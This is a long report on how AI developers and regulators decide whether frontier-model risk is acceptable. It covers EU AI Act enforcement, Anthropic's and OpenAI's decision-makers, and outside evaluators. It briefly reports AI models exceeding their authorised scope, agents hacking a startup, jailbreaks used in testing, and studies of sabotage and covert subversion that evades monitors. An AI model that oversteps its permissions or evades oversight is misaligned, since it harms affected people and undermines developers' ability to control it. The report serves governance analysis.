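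The commitment has no rule on which rank may make the decision under Measure 4.2, whereas ICAO's annex requires aviation service providers to define which levels of management may accept risk. A developer could let its head of product accept the risk at the highest tier it has reached. The AI Office would learn of this only after the decision, from the Model Report, which has to describe how the company decided.

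### The duty to use independent evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires the developer to have both its own staff and qualified outsiders test the model. An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and if the developer does not control its conclusions. The developer must give outside evaluators adequate access, which may include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, and the chapter treats 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

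A developer does not need outside evaluators in two cases, one of which is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This broadly means that the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and raises no new kind of risk. A company's new flagship will seldom qualify, because the company usually sells it on its higher scores. The reference model will normally have been through the full assessment, but the developer can also use a model that was already on the market when the chapter appeared, if it knows enough about that model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

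The other exemption applies when the developer looks early for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A search of that length followed by a 20-business-day evaluation takes eight weeks, so a developer in a hurry has some reason to be satisfied with a failed search. The developer must explain in the Model Report why it has no evaluator, and the AI Office can question that explanation.

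The external evaluators' findings inform the developer's determination, but the evaluators do not sign off on the launch and cannot stop it. According to a European Commission workshop notice, the AI Office has been working with experts on requirements for the evaluators' independence and qualifications.

### Who signed, and what binds the rest

The European Commission's list in September 2026 named 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Not all of them build models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply to them. xAI signed only that chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports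 that Meta declined to sign.

Article 55 still binds Meta if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. A company that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Bertuzzi expected signatories to get lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and the AI Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

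Whether a developer has signed the Code matters most for risk acceptance. Article 55 requires every developer to mitigate systemic risk, but it does not mention acceptance criteria or a decision not to proceed. A company outside the Code therefore has no explicit duty to define in advance what it would refuse to release. It might still have to do so in practice if the Commission accepted nothing less as adequate.

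The EU Code of Practice states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission may approve a code through an implementing act that gives it "general validity" across the EU (provisions reproduced at ai-act-law.eu).

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its online edition of the Act sets out the powers it now has.

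Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the documents it has prepared, including those behind its risk assessment, and any further information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

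*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules, allows the European Commission to ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, so the company cannot learn the tests.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can respond before the Commission decides on a fine, and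 the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The clause in Article 93 on measures to comply with the Act refers to Articles 53 and 54, which contain duties for general-purpose models as a whole, but not to Article 55. If the AI Office finds the reasoning in a Model Report weak, it could pursue a fine for a breach of Article 55, but it apparently has to evaluate the model before it can request better safeguards. The clause on withdrawal and recall requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". As worded, Article 93 oddly makes it easier to request withdrawal or recall than better safeguards, though a court might well read further conditions into the withdrawal clause.

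### Why this is not prior approval

A new airliner has to wait if the FAA is short of staff and falls behind on its certification. The AI Act does not make a model's launch depend on any decision by the Commission, so a model can go on sale even if the AI Office falls behind. If the AI Office does not respond to a Model Report, that does not mean it has found the risk acceptable.

Aviation and the AI Act also differ in who has to act first. An aircraft manufacturer has to show compliance before it gets approval, whereas an AI developer has to keep its reasons ready and the Commission has to notice a problem, gather evidence and act. The selective reviews in European air traffic control fall in between. A provider has to wait for approval of any change the authority chooses to review, a requirement with no equivalent in the AI Act.

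Under its procedural rules, the European Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, in urgent cases with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only to find, on a first look, that the developer has infringed the AI Act. In principle the Commission could use this power to stop a launch, but it would need to know about the danger beforehand, and the Model Report may not have arrived by then. The power would also be hard to use against a developer that had done everything the Act requires but had accepted a risk the Commission would have refused.

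### How the Commission has used its powers

From August 2025, the AI Office held technical dialogues with developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission described these dialogues as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where they were not sufficient. But in March 2026 an official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

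The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of the powers taking effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

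One set of questions covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the dialogues. According to Mondaq, the figure of more than 30 refers only to this second set, so the number asked about safety may be much smaller. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models.

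On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that he also mentioned restricting, withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases, and that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. OpenAI, a signatory of the Code, had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra eight days before Regnier spoke. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building secure environments where it could test advanced models itself.

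In October it was still reviewing the replies, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken a rule, but questions about external evaluations test a part of the chapter where a developer has an incentive to do the minimum.

The AI Office's capacity is a further limit. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. They have to read reports from every company with a model in this class, and the FAA's experience with the MAX shows what can happen when a small office depends on the manufacturer to point out what matters. The AI Office has since opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models, and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These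 changes give it some sources of information other than the developer.

### The arguments over self-determination

In a statement carried by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting describe the Code as a voluntary tool that sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. This partly explains why they left developers to judge their own systemic risk. The Act makes developers responsible for assessing and mitigating that risk and contains no approval step, and a voluntary code could hardly have added one.

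The chapter's recitals give further reasons, though they don't defend self-determination directly. They describe the best methods for making these models safe as "an evolving challenge", so a fixed technical standard might soon be out of date. They say that a developer that achieves equal or better safety by other means should get credit for it, and that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. They also invoke the precautionary principle where the scientific data don't allow a full assessment. The developer knows its model best and can test it throughout training, long before a regulator would see anything.

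These are good reasons to let developers choose their methods, but weaker reasons to let them choose the limit. Uncertainty about how to measure a model's hacking ability does not make the developer the right party to decide how much risk of a large cyberattack the public should bear. The defenders could correctly reply that nobody else has a better number for now, since AI has no accident record like the one behind the airliner limit, but this only shows that any limit would be rough.

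Another objection to letting developers judge their own risk is that they earn revenue if they find it acceptable. A developer can also revise its framework. It must publish an explanation of the changes or send one to the AI Office, but no rule in the chapter expressly prevents it from raising a risk tier as a model approaches it. The developer must give a justification that states its margins, assumptions and points of failure. This requirement restrains a company that worries about the AI Office's response more than one that expects the regulator to be busy or thinks the fine worth paying.

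These risks are also hard to correct afterwards. Samwald and colleagues' list of features that can make a risk systemic includes harm that spreads faster than safeguards can respond and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse. A recall can prevent further use of a model that the developer still controls, but it cannot undo an attack the model has already helped carry out.

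## Who makes the decision inside AI companies

The EU Code of Practice doesn't specify which rank in a company may accept systemic risk, so each developer sets its own rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide together. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides or appoints someone else to decide. Neither company sends a decision to a higher rank solely because the assessed risk is higher, though Anthropic's board must approve one kind of argument.

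Nine AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, have capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A threshold determines when a model needs stronger safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether the model has reached it, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether to go ahead.

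### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The company's experts assess the residual risk from each threat and draft the report. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it.

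They then send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A board can normally overrule or replace its chief executive, but under the policy Anthropic's directors ordinarily learn of the decision after it is made.

Because two people share the decision, the officer could arguably block a release by refusing to agree. On paper, that is more power than an airline's safety manager has, but the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two decision-makers. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its resources and receives complaints about breaches of it, which is a lot for one member of staff.

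The board and the Trust must approve some decisions to proceed that rely on the argument that a model adds little to the risk from other developers. GovAI describes version 3.0 as requiring their approval when a decision rests partly on this argument, but under version 3.4 the argument has to play "a major role". Someone has to decide what counts as major, and the policy gives questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would otherwise have the final say.

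New models often arrive between Risk Reports. If Anthropic releases one that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. For a model that only its own staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. The policy's approval procedure applies to Risk Reports. Between reports, the policy expressly calls for only the officer's approval. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic reviews the internal deployments it made in the meantime and discusses whether they still look reasonable.

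Suppose Anthropic's experts rate the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "very low" in one report and "low" for a new model two months later. The ratings may not be comparable, because a Risk Report assesses several models together and the separate analysis covers only one. The safeguards may also have changed. Even if the ratings are comparable, the same two people could accept either risk, or a "moderate" one. The policy does not assign a number or rank to any of these words. At the mountain airline, a risk that moved from 1B to 2B would start to require a signature.

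### OpenAI's single decision-maker

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company began rewriting it in August 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the framework went back to 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. OpenAI appears not to have replaced the framework by late November, so the April 2025 rules are still the best guide to who decides.

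Under OpenAI's rules, staff test a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. If the model has reached a threshold, the group also receives a report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones.

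The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive has designated. OpenAI states unusually directly that this person makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". The advisory group cannot delay a decision by withholding its advice, because the chief executive may decide without it. The chief executive or the designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. An adviser who keeps recommending against launches could therefore lose the seat within a year, though the framework describes the short terms as a way to bring in fresh perspectives.

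OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. This is a clearer power than Anthropic's policy gives its board. But OpenAI's framework doesn't require the committee to see a case before launch, and reversing a release may come too late if someone has already used the model in an attack.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model's capability level affects which safeguards it needs and when, but the same person accepts the remaining risk at the High and Critical levels. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated as Critical in cybersecurity, therefore needed no higher approval than a model at High.

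The framework also allows the chief executive to delegate the decision. It sets no minimum rank for the designee and no level of risk above which the chief executive must decide in person. Unlike an airline, OpenAI does not have to define which levels of management may accept a risk. Its chief executive could let a vice-president accept the risk of a Critical model without breaking the framework.

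In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It sets three capability tiers for most of its risks but assigns no tier its own decision-maker. For further detail on deployment decisions, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework.

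It does have the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's most advanced models in the EU, oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. It is unclear whether they could stop a European launch that the chief executive in California had approved. ICAO wants clear lines of accountability in airline groups to prevent the same uncertainty.

OpenAI described further changes in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model has to pass one safety review before employees can use it outside research and another before its public release. This helps because it is easier to stop a model before customers depend on it. OpenAI also says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group reviews every deployment in scope, so "may" could refer to routine steps that more junior staff decide.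 If so, OpenAI has the beginnings of a system that assigns decisions by seniority, and it matters a great deal which steps it treats as routine.

| Question | Anthropic, policy version 3.4 | OpenAI, framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | The company's experts | Staff run the tests; the Safety Advisory Group assesses capability and residual risk |
| Who recommends? | No fixed body; staff, and usually outsiders, comment on the draft | The Safety Advisory Group |
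| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designee |
| Who can overrule them? | The board and the Trust can withhold approval if the argument about competitors plays a major role | The board can reverse any decision |
| What does the board see? | The decision, the report and the internal feedback, normally after approval | The process, plus any reports its committee demands |
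| What does the company publish? | Risk Reports and some analyses of single models, with redactions | Test results and the reasons for major deployments, with redactions |
| Does a higher risk go to a higher rank? | No, apart from the argument about competitors | No |

### How this compares with an aviation ladder

At both companies, the decision about a major model goes to the chief executive, which is also where escalation ends at an airline. Only the board is above the chief executive, so the lack of further escalation inside the company is not a fault in itself.

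The best reason to escalate risk decisions in aviation is that senior people control more money and can pay for better precautions. A chief executive who makes the decision from the outset already has that control. OpenAI benefited from this in August, when it stopped work that did not meet its new security requirements. Its vice-president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, said staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A junior safety engineer probably could not have imposed that delay on the company's research teams.

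OpenAI also uses risk to determine which deployments go through its process. The Preparedness Framework covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold and whose risks an earlier safeguards report doesn't address. A slightly modified version of a model that was below High usually needs no further safety measures. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the advisory group decides. Minor changes therefore don't go to the chief executive, but a model that has just reached High and one that is well past Critical both do.

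Sending the decision to the board as well would involve people who have not spent months preparing the launch, and the chief executive would have to explain the risk to someone entitled to refuse. The usual objection is that directors meet infrequently and know less than the staff, so their approval could become a formality. This is a good argument against sending them every release, but a much weaker one against a rule that covers only the highest class, such as Critical models at OpenAI, because few models would reach it.

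Anthropic has already written a rule of this kind, but the approval it requires depends on the argument for proceeding. If the company accepted a high risk because it thought the model's benefits were large enough, two signatures would be enough. If it accepted the same risk mainly because competitors were no safer, the board and the Trust would have to approve the report. Anthropic has reason to distrust the argument about competitors, since any developer can make it. But any developer can also overestimate the benefits of its own model, so it is hard to see why only the argument about competitors should require the board's approval.

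An airline also escalates decisions about accepting risk only within the company, but the state has at least examined the safety management system (SMS) that governs this process. When an AI developer's chief executive also has the final say on the company's limits, a check by the board matters more than it would at an airline.

### Two decisions from 2026

Anthropic determined on 10 February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, a threshold in the policy it replaced two weeks later. The threshold was for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a case that identified the most immediate risks from misalignment and explained how it had mitigated them.

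The company admitted that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work it was given, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. The report made the company less dependent on a doubtful judgement. Even so, OpenAI describes a more cautious practice in its governance framework. It says it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

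In the announcement, Anthropic calls the result "our determination" and does not name the person who made it. Outsiders can tell that the decision was close, but not whether anyone involved thought the model had crossed the threshold.

By contrast, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI named it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

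Two of OpenAI's published rules would support this. The Preparedness Framework lists claims the company can use to show that a model won't cause severe harm by itself, and one is that the model consistently understands and follows instructions. That claim is hard to make for a model that exceeds its authorisation. Under the governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level unless it adds sufficient safeguards. OpenAI's phrase "our safety standards" fits both rules, but it doesn't show whether the chief executive acted on the advisory group's recommendation, pressure from the board or his own judgement.

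The decision shows that a developer can refuse to release its own finished model, at some loss to itself. But a model that ignores its permissions is also a poor product, and OpenAI had just had a summer of incidents with agents that did the same, so safety and commercial interest may well have favoured the same decision. A harder test would be a model that does exactly what its customers ask but puts mainly other people at risk.

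On 28 September, OpenAI also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, although OpenAI conceded that it would be hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. These should give the decision-maker better evidence, provided that someone is willing to reject a weak one, which did not happen with the Nimrod's.

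### Safety officers and board committees

A chief executive who accepts a model's risk also answers for the company's revenue and its position against competitors. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting around the company's internal rules for using the models. Anthropic does not commit to adopting these controls if other companies do not.

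One common protection is to keep safety staff separate from the people who build and sell the product. OpenAI reduced this separation in 2026, after it released GPT-5.6. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left and that Glaese, who is responsible for research and safety, took over the safety department. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said merging safety with research would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development, product design and launch decisions.

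That is an advantage, because a safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch can do little except object. But the same executive now answers both for research progress and for the staff who might want to slow it down. Under the arrangement that normally satisfies the EU Code, the executive who conducts the risk assessments does not also run research. OpenAI has kept a separate head of preparedness, who works on severe risks, so it may still meet that standard, depending on who conducts the assessments and whom that person reports to.

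The Safety and Security Committee is OpenAI's main check above the chief executive. OpenAI first set it up to make recommendations, then announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The board has substantial power to reverse decisions, but outsiders can't tell whether that power is going unused or deterring risky plans. If the chief executive drops a plan because the committee would have rejected it, there may be no reversal to report.

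A board can also control the rules themselves, and Anthropic's arrangement for this is stronger than OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and the chief executive decides, as with deployments. He can therefore change the rules that limit his own decisions, unless the board steps in.

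This matters because the rules change often. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of the revisions altered or clarified a capability threshold. The July revision concerns models that could automate AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. If AI tools doubled the speed of progress while a chip shortage halved it, the overall speed would not change, and the second condition would not be met under the July wording.

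Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady overall pace could stay steady. That is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose. But crossing it also triggers the company's commitments to delay in two competitive situations, and makes outside review compulsory for a heavily redacted Risk Report. A narrower threshold means these duties apply later or less often. Anthropic at least publishes each change with an explanation.

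### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an early forum post, quotes the company's description of the Trust as an independent body of five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and would elect a majority of its board within four years. The first trustees included Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND.

The power to choose directors can change how a company behaves over several years, but it has little effect on an imminent launch. The Trust's other powers were limited until April 2026, when Anthropic let it request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also promised the Trust regular briefings.

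An early commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that the Trust would not meaningfully check the company in practice. The same commenter thought the board could lawfully dismiss the chief executive in the public interest, even at great cost to shareholders, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. If that is right, it is still unclear whether directors would use this power against a successful chief executive. The Trust gained new powers in April, after the comment was written, and they answer part of the criticism. A trustee who suspects that a report is too optimistic can now ask for an outsider's opinion without the chief executive's permission.

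### Employees who object

Employees are often the only people who can compare a published safety report with what happened. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its scaling policy, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not an investigation has substantiated them, and the company promises to protect people who report. In March 2026, Anthropic published expanded reporting rules, which also let employees ask informally whether something would be a breach.

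Anthropic also shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees and gives the remaining staff a version with minimal redactions. Until July, its rule was to share the full report with all staff with regular clearance, but the company decided that some material was too sensitive for such a large group. Even 200 readers make it hard to hide a serious omission from everyone outside management.

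Some evidence suggests that Anthropic checks itself and discloses what it finds. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Because the lapses were small and admitting them did the company little harm, they are weak evidence of how it would handle a breach that threatened a major launch.

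OpenAI also has a policy for raising concerns, and its employees can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation on a model. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They responded with an open letter to the board, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. In it, they called on OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers warned that firing them could discourage others from speaking openly.

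OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can mishandle confidential material while trying to draw attention to a danger, and a company can enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against a critic. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without the evidence from the investigation, and OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment cases private. Whichever account is right, a researcher with doubts about a model may have become more careful about whom to tell.

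Neither company promises to publish the advice its decision-makers received. OpenAI commits to giving its reasons for a major deployment, but not the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic sends internal criticism of a Risk Report to the board and the Trust, but does not commit to publishing it. Readers of either company's reports therefore cannot tell whether the chief executive followed or overruled the safety staff's advice. Both companies could add a sentence to each report stating whether the safety staff had agreed, without revealing technical secrets.

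## What outside evaluators and auditors of AI developers can and cannot do

An outsider working inside an AI company might learn things its published reports omit, such as whether the safety staff opposed a launch. Since October 2026 a few outsiders have had desks at Anthropic. What they can do about a worrying discovery depends on their powers.

Outside evaluators and auditors of an AI developer may have up to four powers. The first is to see internal information, such as training records and the company's own test results. The second is to test the model themselves, which helps because the company's results only cover the questions its staff thought to ask. The third is to publish their findings without the company's consent. The fourth is to refuse approval, so that the company cannot lawfully release the model until they agree, just as the FAA can refuse a type certificate. Outsiders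 who have the first three powers but not the fourth are carrying out external review, while the power to refuse makes it external sign-off.

An outside auditor might check whether a developer followed its own policy, and an outside evaluator might estimate how much risk remains. Neither of these amounts to deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. In November 2024, under their earlier names, they published the results of their first joint pre-release test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. The testers also used jailbreaks,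 prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, to obtain answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

These results show what the model could do, but a score of 36% is neither a pass nor a fail, because the two institutes had no published limit for hacking skill. An aviation regulator, by contrast, can compare a failure rate with a published limit.

Access has since become more regular. According to the consultancy EY, the US government announced on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had agreed with several leading developers to examine their models before release. An executive order in June formalised the opportunity for such reviews. The administration had shelved an earlier draft of the order after White House officials and the industry raised concerns about innovation. The agreements remain voluntary, so a developer does not need CAISI's approval to launch a model.

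### METR's reviews of company reports

METR, the nonprofit that compared developers' frontier frameworks, also reviews developers' own risk reports. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees, so it could examine some of the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusions as well as the published text.

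METR's reviews come closer to assessing residual risk than a compliance check would, because METR asks whether the company's argument about the risk is sound. But the public often gets them late. METR published its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March 2026, 30 days after Anthropic's determination about that model. Its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic may have heard the criticisms earlier, but outsiders could not use them while the decision was still open.

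METR also evaluates some models before deployment, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. Such an evaluation can influence a release if the developer allows enough time to act on it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted them to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

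The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms that gave METR considerable freedom. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information, or the models' architecture.

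Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the withheld material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. So METR has a fair chance of learning whether Anthropic's safety staff objected to a launch.

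Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company plans three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly.
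- The third tier, which METR has, combines employee-like access with similar rights to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks because the banks know their own risks best, but it admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners represent a regulator that can give the bank orders, while METR's team does not and was chosen by Anthropic. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. These conditions remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator may still hesitate to publish something that could make it lose access.

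### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get some of the internal resources its researchers have, which can include source code, training data and monitoring systems.

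The agreements are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to the terms that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
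- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports on its answers to these questions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to attest to this and Apollo finds no record of it, the public won't learn of the claim. However, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

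METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this covers less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, and cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment for early 2027 that would include how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares this to contract work.

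Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the assessors may speak to. An assessor who wanted to know whether the Safety Advisory Group had opposed a launch might never meet anyone from that group.

Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge, because the engagements are short and the assessors cannot read internal messages. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October also see the arrangement as a retreat. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and more access may follow. For now the critics have the better argument, because an employee doing similar work would not need permission for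 each conversation.

### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Each company agrees to control and monitor its models, to have an internal team check those controls, and to designate an independent board committee to oversee the work. It also agrees to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

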